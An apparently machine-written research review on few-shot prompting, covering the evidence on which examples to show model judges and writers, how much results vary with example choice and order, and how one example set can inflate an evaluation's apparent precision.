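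Choosing examples at random is a stronger alternative than it sounds. It needs no ratings, development set or extra computing, and it doesn't systematically favor long, typical or similar examples. Its main weakness is that a single draw can produce poor examples. None of the experiments above compared it with choosing the highest-rated answers, because nearly all of their pools contained answers that were simply correct.

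### High, low and mixed examples for model judges

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) compared high-rated and low-rated examples in prompts for a model judge. It used about 1,750 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies one correct and three incorrect answers to each question. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and got a question right if it scored the correct answer higher than the other three. In some runs, the prompt also contained an answer to a different question and a score that GPT-5.4 had given it earlier.

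| Reference answer in the prompt | Accuracy with one score per answer | Accuracy with eight scores averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A correct answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| An incorrect answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With single scores, an incorrect reference answer helped slightly more than a correct one. Lail and Markham suggest that it may be easier for a judge to tell a new answer apart from a known bad one than to match it to a good one. But the difference was only 1.4 points, and the 95% margin of error on the 71.7% baseline is 2.1 points either way. The advantage also disappeared when they averaged eight scores, and averaging raised accuracy far more than any reference answer did.

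Without a reference answer, averaging eight scores per answer instead of using one cut the share of questions spoiled by ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. Like averaging, a reference answer may have helped by making scores a little less erratic. A reference answer from another category gave the same accuracy as a correct one from the same category, which suggests that its content mattered little. Telling the judge in one sentence what to look for worked better, with an accuracy of 74.7% for single scores and 83.6% for averages. The funder may likewise get more from telling the judge what makes a critique good than from showing it a good critique.

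Modarres and colleagues wanted a model to rank their Persian texts, on subjects such as love and despair, as human raters had. They showed GPT-4.1, the model that did best with examples, either the highest-rated texts, the lowest-rated texts, or a mixture of high, medium and low. GPT-4.1 agreed best with the human raters when it saw the mixture, but they give figures only for that set, so the size of its advantage is unknown. Those correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.18 for attractiveness to 0.50 for elaboration.

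Mixed examples were therefore the best of the three options, but all three may have been worse than using no examples. In pilot tests with several models, examples generally lowered the models' agreement with people, and in the main test they left the scores largely unchanged. The wording of the prompt made a considerable difference. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the question about fluency, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores correlated at only 0.33 with its old ones. Researchers who compare example sets using only one wording could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the examples.

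Results were somewhat better for scoring research. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* tested ten models on 2,780 health and life science papers, with one example from each of four quality levels in the prompt. It compared the models' scores with two imperfect standards: the average score that expert panels had given each paper's university department, and scores given to individual papers by one of the researchers, who was not an expert in those fields. Adding examples brought the scores closer to the department averages for nine of the ten models, but closer to the individual scores for only six. If examples made no difference, six or more models would improve by chance about 38% of the time.

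Each model scored every paper five times, usually with a different combination of examples, and the final score was the average. The study suggests that varying the examples gave a wider range of scores to average, and that this may have mattered more than anything the models learned from the examples about what good research looks like. The one-star example did not make the models harsher overall. Llama 4 sometimes mistakenly scored the four examples as well as the new paper.

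Random answers without ratings can help a judge too. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) had a model write answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, for ten questions in four languages. Another model's scores for these answers were closest to the intended ones when its prompt included eight randomly chosen answers with no scores attached. Seeing the range of possible answers may have been enough. However, the intended scores reflect only what the first model was meant to write, and people might have rated the answers differently.

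### From judging to writing

These results are little evidence of which examples to show a model that has to write something. A bad answer with a low score shows a judge model what the low end of its scale means, but a model that writes may copy the bad answer's faults. Under the inference account, a weak critique with no warning attached is evidence of a weak writer. Results outside judging mostly suggest that bad examples do harm, since examples with random decisions led to worse plans and examples with irrelevant answers generally made Zhao and colleagues' assistants worse.

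The funder could label a weak critique as weak and explain what is wrong with it. The model might then learn what to avoid, as a junior reviewer would, or it might still copy some of the critique's faults. A judge's improvement of one or two points is no reason to expect either outcome.

There is less evidence from writing tasks, and much of it compares prompts that include examples with prompts that don't. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people rated how likely they would be to buy products thought up by GPT-4 or by human participants. Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the human ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49.3% for its ideas with examples. Of the 40 best ideas, 20 came from the 100 that GPT-4 produced with examples, 15 from the 100 it produced without them, and 5 from the 200 human ideas. This suggests that examples can help with creative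 work, but the comparison includes only one pool of ideas produced with examples, so it can't show whether better-rated examples lead to better ideas.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing the choice of examples when they searched for a fourth example, and most of the candidates they tried helped. The choice may matter more for a difficult research critique than for an everyday request, particularly if only a few reviewers in the pool noticed the important kinds of flaw.

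In writing, too, a high rating seems to be a weak reason to prefer one good example to another. The selection effect applies to ratings of any kind of answer, and an example that repeats the others is likely to add little. The funder could therefore use the ratings to remove poor critiques and choose the final five on other grounds.

Under the earlier assumptions, with one rating per critique, the twenty highest-rated critiques would have an average rating of 81 and an average quality of about 70. Five chosen from those twenty would average about 5 points lower in quality than the top five, though their ratings would average 9 points lower. But the funder would have 15,504 possible sets to choose from, and could pick critiques that find different kinds of flaw, reach different verdicts and are not all long. It is uncertain whether that variety would help more than the 5 points of quality.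 The funder could find out by having experts compare critiques written with each kind of set, without knowing which was which.

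## How much do results change when different examples are drawn?

Suppose the funder picks five varied critiques from the twenty best, and a colleague picks a different five from the same twenty. Both choices are reasonable. If the model writes much better critiques with one set than with the other, the result of testing either set alone depends as much on those five examples as on the model. Researchers have measured such differences since 2021, and the first ones they found were alarmingly large.

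### From near chance to 93%

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then had it label new ones. They drew ten sets of four reviews and tried each set in every possible order. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Accuracy could still vary widely with 16 examples or a larger model.

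"Calibrate Before Use" traced the variation in GPT-3's results to biases towards certain answers. GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in the examples, especially those near the end of the prompt. When the prompt showed three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favoured words common in training text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common classes, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". On factual questions, half of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, though only a quarter should have.

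Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias by asking the model to label an input with no content, such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review with a 60% probability of being positive then counts as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 is 1.05. Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. With one prompt, the model could tell good reviews from bad ones but leaned towards "positive", and raising the threshold for that label from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%.

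Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, looked for orders of examples that worked well in general and found none. An order that gave one GPT-2 model 88.7% accuracy gave a smaller GPT-2 model 51.6%. The rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. The largest GPT-3's accuracy varied little between orders on film reviews (a standard deviation of 0.6 points), but much more on telling subjective sentences from objective ones (7.3 points). Most of the bad orders made a model give nearly everything the same label. Calibration raised accuracy here too, but the variation between orders remained high.

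### Ten example sets in ten orders

These early studies showed that both the choice and the order of examples could matter, but not which mattered more. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly on 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, and on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The tasks included sorting news articles, answering multiple-choice questions and solving maths problems. For each task, they drew ten sets of 8 to 28 examples, put each set in ten orders and tested the prompts on 500 questions.

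If a(i, j) is the accuracy with example set i in order j, and SD is the standard deviation, the two measures are

selection sensitivity = average over the orders j of SD[a(1, j), …, a(10, j)]

order sensitivity = average over the sets i of SD[a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10)]

Average selection sensitivity was 0.0225, or 2.25 percentage points, and average order sensitivity was 0.0197. Selection sensitivity was about 9% higher than order sensitivity in classification and 46% higher in maths, where the models wrote out their answers. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (0.0234) than to selection (0.0198).

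With a standard deviation of about two points, a three-point difference between two prompts' scores is weak evidence that one has a better instruction. Suppose the funder tests two equally good instructions, each with its own randomly drawn example set. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.25 × √2, or about 3.2 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one instruction will beat the other by more than 3.2 points about one time in three, and by more than 6.2 points about one time in twenty.

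The improvement since 2021 is also smaller than it looks, because the 39-point gap was between the best and worst results. With an order sensitivity of 1.97 points, the best and worst of 24 orders would typically be nearly 8 points apart.

Some combinations of model and task are much less stable than the averages suggest. When Llama-3.1-8B sorted encyclopedia entries, its selection sensitivity was 13.2 points and its order sensitivity was 8.8. Gemma-3 27B, the largest open model, had a selection sensitivity of 9.3 points on multiple-choice questions. Trying 128 example orders on a separate development set and keeping the best raised Llama's accuracy on the encyclopedia entries from 33% to 64%. However, good orders did not carry over between tasks. The best order for one maths benchmark did no better than an average order on the other.

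The figure of 46% probably overstates how much more selection matters than order. Li and colleagues tried to keep the order fixed in the maths tasks by sorting each set of examples alphabetically and then shuffling every set in the same way. But a maths problem's alphabetical position is arbitrary, so drawing a new set also puts an unrelated problem last, and selection sensitivity includes some of the effect of order. If the two effects are independent, their variances add, so the variance due to order can be subtracted. In maths, selection sensitivity was about 2.2 points and order sensitivity about 1.5, which leaves √(2.2² − 1.5²), or about 1.6 points, for the examples themselves. On this estimate, selection and order matter about equally in maths as well.

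Using a fixed rule to choose the examples doesn't remove the variation either. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested two small models on extracting information from scanned forms, with three examples in every prompt. Scores still differed between sets of examples chosen by the same rule. The funder's rule of picking five varied examples from the top twenty would leave the same kind of variation, though nobody knows how much. In all these studies, a program could check the answers, but a program can't check a research critique in the same way.

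### Drafting decision models from Dutch law

A study of legal drafting is closer to the funder's kind of work. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) used 95 sets of rules from a Dutch government website that tells people, for instance, whether a wind turbine needs a permit. GPT-5.1 produced each set from the text of the law, with one finished set for another activity as an example. Graus generated each set five times, with a different random example each time, and repeated this for four versions of the prompt.

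For 58 targets, a program could compare the decisions of the generated rules with those of the official rules. With the most detailed prompt, the two sets of decisions agreed on 53% of test cases on average. Counting only the best of each target's five runs, a third of the generated rule sets matched the official decisions in every case, and half matched in at least 90% of cases. Graus concludes that the choice of example determines whether a run succeeds. But he didn't run any target twice with the same example, so some of the difference between runs could be random.

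Surprisingly, with only the legal text in the prompt, targets whose five examples were more similar to one another had more variation in the structure of the generated rules, with a correlation of 0.50. Graus suggests that similar examples may reinforce patterns that don't suit the target. That explanation is hard to accept, because each prompt contained only one example and the model never saw the five together. The targets also included two types of rule set, and a correlation could arise solely from one type having both more similar examples and less consistent results.

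The correlation fell to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant when the prompt also listed the inputs and outputs that the rules should have. Adding this list improved the structure of the generated rules by 37% for one type and 54% for the other. The funder could similarly tell the model which parts of a proposal to assess and which verdicts it may give. Graus's result doesn't give the funder a reason to avoid similar critiques, nor does it show that putting five varied critiques in one prompt would make the output more consistent.

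### How many examples make the output stable?

If five examples leave too much to chance, the obvious remedy is to use more. Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, measured how many it takes. They define stability by comparing the model's probabilities for the possible answers to a question under two independently drawn example sets of the same size. If these two distributions are p and p′, the output is stable when

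Pr[d(p, p′) ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − ξ

Here d measures how different the distributions are, τ is the largest difference that counts as stable, and ξ is the share of comparisons that may exceed it. Wang and Xia used the Jensen–Shannon divergence for d, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no answer in common. They set ξ at 10% and compared 50 pairs of example sets for each of 200 questions. The table shows the smallest number of examples that met the condition.

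| Task | Examples needed at τ = 0.05 | Examples needed at τ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 16 | 8 |
| Fact retrieval | 24 | 16 |
| Open generation | 32 | 16 |

Even the stricter of these tolerances is fairly loose. On a question with two possible answers, a model could give one answer a probability of 50% with one example set and nearly 80% with another, and the divergence would still be within 0.05. A tolerance of 0.10 allows a change from 50% to nearly 90%. Open generation needed 32 examples to meet the stricter tolerance, almost a third of the funder's pool. That number may not apply to critiques, because for open tasks Wang and Xia compared probabilities over a limited list of candidate answers. They also warn that a model may give the same incorrect answer whichever examples it sees.

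In the 2021 studies, adding examples did not reliably reduce the variation, possibly because more examples help only when they are consistent with each other. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), Qwen3-235B was given between 1 and 50 worked additions with the wrong symbol in place of the plus sign. When the symbol was always ×, the model was very sensitive to it at first, but less so as examples accumulated. When each example had a randomly chosen wrong symbol, the model remained sensitive. The experiment used a single test sum, so it is only weak evidence that a varied set of critiques should still share a layout and a purpose.

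### Examples, sampling and wording

Two answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the examples. The best check on a recent group of models comes from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or an AI image. Each prompt began with four labelled portraits, and the team repeated the whole test with five random draws of these examples, always at temperature 0.

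Four of the models also received the original prompt again, unchanged. The table gives the share of answers that changed between two runs.

| Model | Same examples, run again | Different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

For Claude and Qwen, new examples changed several times as many answers as repeating the run with the same examples. For the two GPT models, most of the apparent effect of new examples also appeared when the examples stayed the same. The repeat took place 15 days later, so its differences could also reflect changes the companies made to their services in between. Without this control, a reader would have attributed nearly all of the GPT models' instability to the examples. The result also makes it harder to attribute the differences between Graus's five runs,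 which used the related GPT-5.1, to the examples alone.

Even the two best models in the test, both released in July 2026, scored differently from draw to draw. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over the five draws, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points and a low of 84.5%. Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These figures slightly overstate the effect of the examples, because each draw also changed a few of the test portraits, and neither model had a repeat run for comparison.

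A model's average score can also stay steady while its individual answers change. Gemma 4 31B's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, yet 29% of its answers changed at least once over six runs. The score stayed steady because changes for the better and for the worse mostly cancelled out. Ranking models requires a steady average, but the funder needs steady answers because they want one sound critique of one proposal.

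Higher temperatures also add variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused requests, running each one with five random seeds. A single run matched the overall verdict of the five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Both figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single run was one of the five that decided the verdict.

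Wording and layout can matter more than temperature, at least for model judges. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature moved one judge's agreement rate by at most 0.6 points, while changing its prompt structure moved it by more than 5 points when the judge evaluated one particular model. The effect was different with another judge and another model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges a pair of prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both prompts for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for 7, though ten questions are too few for a reliable rate.

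*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that repeated runs average out the randomness of sampling, and that using several prompt wordings averages out the effect of any one wording. By the same logic, repeated runs with the same five example critiques don't show how much results would change with a different five.

### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the variation?

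Some of the reported variation may come from the scoring rather than the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt's wording and layout. One common scoring method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options instead of using its written answer, so a change in layout can alter the score even if the model would have written the same answer. Another method requires an exact string of text, so it marks a correct paraphrase as wrong.

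On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the first method ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. For maths answers, a carefully written checking program gave results about as steady as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary.

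This probably explains part of the early findings. The 2021 studies of film reviews also compared the probabilities of label words, and calibration showed that a bad prompt could shift those probabilities even though the model could still tell the reviews apart. This can't explain the portrait results, because the models had to answer "REAL" or "AI" and fewer than 1% of answers in the main test were unclear.

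Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark as right or wrong. Even with human scoring, only 73% of questions across all the benchmarks got the same mark under all 12 prompts, which differed only in wording or layout. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. As with Gemma 4's portraits, the average varied much less than the individual answers.

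Using a model judge also adds a second prompt whose wording can affect the results. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure the judge's sensitivity to wording before assuming that the replacement has no drawbacks. The risk seems small when the judge only has to match an answer to a known correct one, as it did for Hua and colleagues. It is greater when the judge has to rate a critique without a correct answer for comparison.

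Hua and colleagues varied the wording and layout of their prompts, not the examples. Libretto, a company that sells software for testing prompts, varied the examples in an undated blog post, *Does it matter which examples you choose for few-shot prompting?* It had GPT-3.5 Turbo guess films from emojis with 34 different example sets. Accuracy ranged from 51.8% to 71.0%, compared with 57.0% without examples. In the worst set, all three example answers happened to be single words, and this pattern produced both a scoring artefact and a real mistake. The model answered "winniethepooh" without spaces, which a more forgiving scorer would have accepted, but it also answered "bridesmaids" when the film was *Kill Bill*.

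### Open-ended quality

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement for work without a correct answer. The researchers asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. A program scored the ideas for originality from 1 to 5. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in originality, the prompt for 36%, and repeated runs of the same prompt for 11%. The remaining 12% came from prompts that suited some models better than others.

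The prompts that raised originality were instructions, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. Adding one example made no significant difference, and neither did small changes in wording. But the study used the same example throughout, so it doesn't show whether the choice of example matters in open-ended work. It also probably understates the randomness of a single answer. Each response contained about 48 ideas on average and was scored as the average of their scores, so strong and weak ideas largely cancelled out, which doesn't happen with a single critique.

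To measure the effect on critiques, the funder could draw five example sets for one proposal, generate four critiques with each, and have experts score all 20 without knowing which set produced them. At Cooper and colleagues' rate for short texts, the scoring would take between 1 hour 40 minutes and 5 hours. If critiques from the same set differ in quality as much as critiques from different sets, the choice of examples matters little for that proposal, and the funder would gain more by generating several critiques and keeping the best. The result might differ for other proposals, so the funder would need to repeat the test on several.

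## Do examples still help the newest models?

Instruction-tuned models can usually follow a plain request, and reasoning models also generate lengthy reasoning before they answer. The funder might therefore do just as well describing the kind of critique they want instead of including the five critiques. The most careful test of this idea so far used mathematics problems.

### Separating format from reasoning

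Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared prompts with and without worked solutions. They used 1,319 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 5,000 competition problems from the harder MATH benchmark. The models were instruction-tuned and mostly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

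The usual scoring software for GSM8K took the last number in the output as the answer, even when the model had put its answer in a box. A model could solve a problem, add a remark containing another number, and get no credit. Under this scoring, prompts with examples consistently beat prompts without them. When Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the number in the box, prompts without examples scored higher than all the others.

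That first comparison was not quite fair, because they had corrected only the scores for prompts without examples. But another test, which kept the old scoring and replaced parts of the examples with "xxx", supports their explanation. Scores fell when they replaced the questions and fell further when they replaced the solutions too. The remaining phrase "So the answer is" still gave some benefit, although it contains no mathematics. When they removed that as well, scores fell to the level of a prompt without examples.

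Cheng and colleagues then applied the corrected scoring to every prompt, and most of the advantage of examples disappeared. Eight examples generally did no better than none, whether the team picked them at random, by similarity to the problem or by one of five published selection methods. Changing the number of examples produced occasional gains of about 0.2 points. Examples with solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than the ordinary ones but rarely beat a prompt without examples.

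Some small or old models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B) solved significantly more problems with examples even under the corrected scoring, so the examples must have helped them with more than the format.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. In support, they report that replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most cases. But another of their results suggests that examples do affect the answers. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of the problems were the same. The examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, so the total barely changed. Many of Gemma 4's judgements of portraits also changed while their average stayed steady.

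### When examples lower the score

Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, found that examples could harm performance on a much simpler task. They described a penalty shootout in which two teams take five shots each, and asked which team won. Some versions have strange rules, such as scoring by missing the net or winning with the lowest score, but finding the winner still takes only simple counting.

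The 14 models averaged 94.6% over seven sets of rules without examples, but 81.8% when given three correctly solved shootouts under the same rules as examples. The two reasoning models in the test had perfect scores without examples, but with them DeepSeek-R1 averaged 92% and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra 97%. The worst case was Gemma-2-27B, which fell from 48% to 7% under the rules that gave a point for missing the net.

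The strange rules can't be the main cause, because the average also fell from 96.4% to 84.6% under the ordinary rules. Albright and colleagues are not sure what went wrong, but they suggest the models may have been unfamiliar with the layout, which marked questions with a Q and answers with an A. If the example answers named only the winner, they may also have discouraged the models from working through the shots.

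Part of the drop probably comes from harder questions. For the prompts with examples, Albright and colleagues drew all four shootouts, including the one to be solved, from the half that models had found hardest. Even if models had made all their mistakes without examples on that half, their accuracy there would still have been about 89%, so harder questions can explain at most 5 of the 13 points lost. They also probably don't explain the reasoning models' losses, since those models had made no mistakes without examples.

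### Where examples still make a difference

Examples have produced large gains on questions about images. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images and charts that scientists use to study materials. GPT-4o generated 994 of the questions from figures in journal articles, and two experts reviewed them. The team made the other 506 from three collections of labelled microscope images, using a template. The examples were random questions from the same source as the test question. Doctoral researchers in the field answered 89% of the questions correctly. The table shows the accuracy of five models with no examples and with 16.

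| Model | Converted questions, no examples | Converted questions, 16 examples | Generated questions, no examples | Generated questions, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.2% | 73.5% | 62.6% | 65.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 57.7% | 75.7% | 53.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.6% | 61.5% | 61.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 49.6% | 59.8% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.7% | 34.6% | 52.6% | 50.5% |

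GPT-4o gained 21 points only on the converted questions, which repeat the same few labels. More than half of them ask which of three structures appears in an image of a titanium alloy. On those, two examples raised GPT-4o's score from 60% to 88%, and 16 examples raised it only to 89%. The examples came from the same collection of images, so they could show the model what each label looked like there. The generated questions vary much more, so seeing one helps less with answering another, and GPT-4o gained less than three points on them.

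Llama-4-Maverick's 11-point gain on the generated questions fits this explanation less well. Lai and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens, so a model that began with its reasoning could have reached the limit before giving its choice. Examples may have helped Llama-4-Maverick answer with a letter straight away, which would again be a benefit of format.

The number of examples also mattered, in ways that would be hard to predict. On the converted questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43% with two examples, 78% with eight and 61% with sixteen. A user who tried only two would have concluded that examples lowered the score. Two small LLaVA models stopped giving valid answers once they had eight examples, probably because the prompt was too long for them. Weaker models may have more to gain from examples, but they can also be less able to use them.

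Weaker models gained the most from examples in a study of reasoning with exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on inferences that are reasonable but not certain. For example, "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" make it reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, unless Tweety turns out to be a penguin. The models answered yes or no, so random guessing would score about 50%.

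The seven models that scored above 90% without examples gained an average of 0.6 points from them, while the ten that scored below 60% gained an average of 14.6. Llama 2 Chat 7B rose from 51% to 80% and Claude 3 Haiku from 51% to 76%. Claude 3 Opus, the best model without examples, fell from 97% to 90%.

The strongest models had little room to improve, which accounts for some of this difference. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also suggest that the examples clarified what kind of reasoning the question called for. Many models treated "Birds fly" as if it meant that all birds fly, or rejected any conclusion that did not follow with certainty. A model may follow the argument but apply the wrong standard, which a few solved cases can correct. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 78% to 95% with examples. The August version scored 89% without them and 88% with them, so it may have needed less help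 with the question.

### Writing an example instead of reading one

A model can also write its own example before it answers. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, had five models invent a related maths problem, solve it and then solve the real one, all from a single prompt. In a second condition, the model received a problem and solution it had generated earlier, presented as an ordinary example.

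Every model did better on both GSM8K and MATH when it wrote its own example than when it was given one. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 48.8% with no example, 49.1% with one it was given and 57.9% with one it wrote on the spot. Example quality doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o scored 54.6% when it wrote its own examples but 52.2% when Gwak and colleagues gave it those same examples in a new prompt.

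These scores are low for such easy problems because the main experiment left out step-by-step reasoning. When it was included, the benefit of writing an example shrank to about one point on MATH. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 75.4% to 76.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose from 78.2% to 79.1%. Giving GPT-4o-mini an example, instead of having it write one, lowered its score to 72.9%. Reasoning models are therefore likely to gain little from this technique, at least in maths.

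Gwak and colleagues attribute the benefit to the process of creating a problem, but their other tests make that less clear. Llama-3.3-70B scored 32.7% on GSM8K with no example and 35.2% when it wrote one. Writing 50 random letters first gave 33.8%, nearly half the improvement, though a gain that small could be chance. The content of an example can evidently matter too, because Llama scored 41.6% when it received an example with an explanation of why the model had created it, more than when it wrote an example without an explanation.

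The study also didn't compare having the model write an example with giving it one from an expert, since the model wrote every example. The funder could ask a model to invent a flawed proposal and criticise it before assessing the real one, but the invented flaw would be one the model could already find, while an expert's critique might include one it couldn't.

### Current advice on examples

Anthropic's advice on examples has become more measured. In 2024, its *multishot prompting* page called them a "secret weapon" and said that more examples meant better performance, especially on complex tasks. More recently, Anthropic has said that examples "aren't always necessary" and are most useful for explaining concepts or showing a specific format. It has also said that newer Claude models pay very close attention to the details of examples, which makes an accidental detail more likely to carry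 over into the output.

In guidance for models including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic still recommends three to five examples and adds that they should closely resemble the real task, cover unusual cases, and differ enough that the model doesn't pick up an unintended pattern. It also advises using labels to separate the examples from the instructions. In prompts of more than about 20,000 tokens, it recommends putting long documents before the instructions and examples. The funder's prompt could easily reach that length, because each example critique comes with a whole proposal.

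According to the same guidance, examples can include sample reasoning, marked as such, and Claude will apply a similar style to its own reasoning. But a general instruction to think thoroughly often works better than a handwritten plan, because the model's reasoning "frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe". The guidance includes no measurements of when sample reasoning helps.

In November 2026, Mike Caulfield, who writes the newsletter *The End(s) of Argument*, made a stronger case for examples of reasoning. Downes (2026), in *The “Model Library” Approach to Prompting*, describes Caulfield's proposal as a move away from lists of instructions. The user instead gives the model examples of the reasoning they expect, a collection Caulfield calls a model library. Downes, who writes about education, compares this to how people learn. No teacher can supply rules for every situation, but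 worked examples can help a student recognise typical patterns.

This is an argument from analogy, and the maths results give some reason for caution. Cheng and colleagues gave strong models the reasoning of even stronger ones and found little or no benefit. However, those models' training data probably included many worked maths solutions. It is much less likely to have included examples of how a particular funder's reviewers weigh a weak control group against an original idea, so a library of such reasoning could still give the models new information.

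### Why both patterns can be true

The inference account explains why the same examples can matter a lot to one model and very little to another. In the earlier worked example, the right kind of answer started at a probability of 1%, and each exemplar multiplied its odds by ten. Suppose instead that a newer model starts at 95% from the request alone. One exemplar still multiplies the odds by ten, from 19 to 1 to 190 to 1, but this raises the probability only to 99.5%, a gain of less than five percentage points.

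Examples also have side effects, such as leading the model to give short answers or repeat an accidental pattern. When a model has little left to gain from examples, even a small side effect can make the overall result worse. This may have happened to the reasoning models in the shootouts, which could already do the task perfectly.

Examples can help even when the request is clear. The questions about titanium alloys named all three possible answers, but GPT-4o still needed examples of what each one looked like in those images. Examples seem to help most when they give the model useful information that is missing from both the request and its training. For a maths problem with a clear instruction about the answer's format, examples may have nothing left to add. However, this explanation was fitted to the results after the fact, and none of these studies set out to test it by varying how much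 the request left open.

A request to "write a critique of this proposal" leaves open details such as the length, the severity and which weaknesses the funder cares about. Examples probably still help even a new model with these, although clear instructions might help as much. Finding an error in a power calculation is more like solving a maths problem, and the five critiques may help very little with that.

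The funder could separate the two effects much as Cheng and colleagues did. The model would write critiques with and without examples, and experts would score each critique both in its original form and as a plain list of its objections. If the critiques written with examples scored higher only in their original form, the examples had improved the presentation, and a few sentences of instructions might be enough to replace them.

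## How can a small set of examples mislead an evaluation?

Suppose the funder puts five expert critiques in a prompt, generates critiques of 300 new proposals, and has experts score them. These critiques average 6.8 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for critiques written without examples. The half-point gain may be due to a lucky choice of examples, because all 300 critiques in the first group came from the same five. Even 300 scores in each group can't show whether a different five would work as well.

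### Three hundred critiques from one example set

The standard error of an average is the typical distance between it and the average that unlimited testing would give. To calculate it here, treat each score as the sum of three parts:

score = overall average + set effect + response effect

The set effect is how much better or worse the critiques are with one particular example set, and every critique generated with that set shares it. The response effect covers everything else, such as the difficulty of the proposal and the randomness of sampling. With S example sets and N responses in all, the measured average contains the mean of S set effects and the mean of N response effects. The variance of a mean is the variance of one effect divided by the number of effects, and the variances of independent effects add, so

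SE² = σ²(set)/S + σ²(response)/N

Here σ(set) and σ(response) are the standard deviations of the two effects. The formula assumes that the funder draws the sets independently from one pool, collects the same number of responses for each set and uses a different proposal for each response. It also assumes that the response effects are unrelated to each other and to the set effects.

Suppose σ(set) is 0.5 points and σ(response) is 1.5 points. The table gives the standard error for 300 responses.

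| Example sets | Responses per set | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.09 |

Someone who ignores the variation between example sets uses only the second term of the formula, which gives an error of 0.09 however many sets there are. With one set, the true error is nearly six times as large. The funder's half-point improvement would appear to be four standard errors when it is about one, so it could easily be chance.

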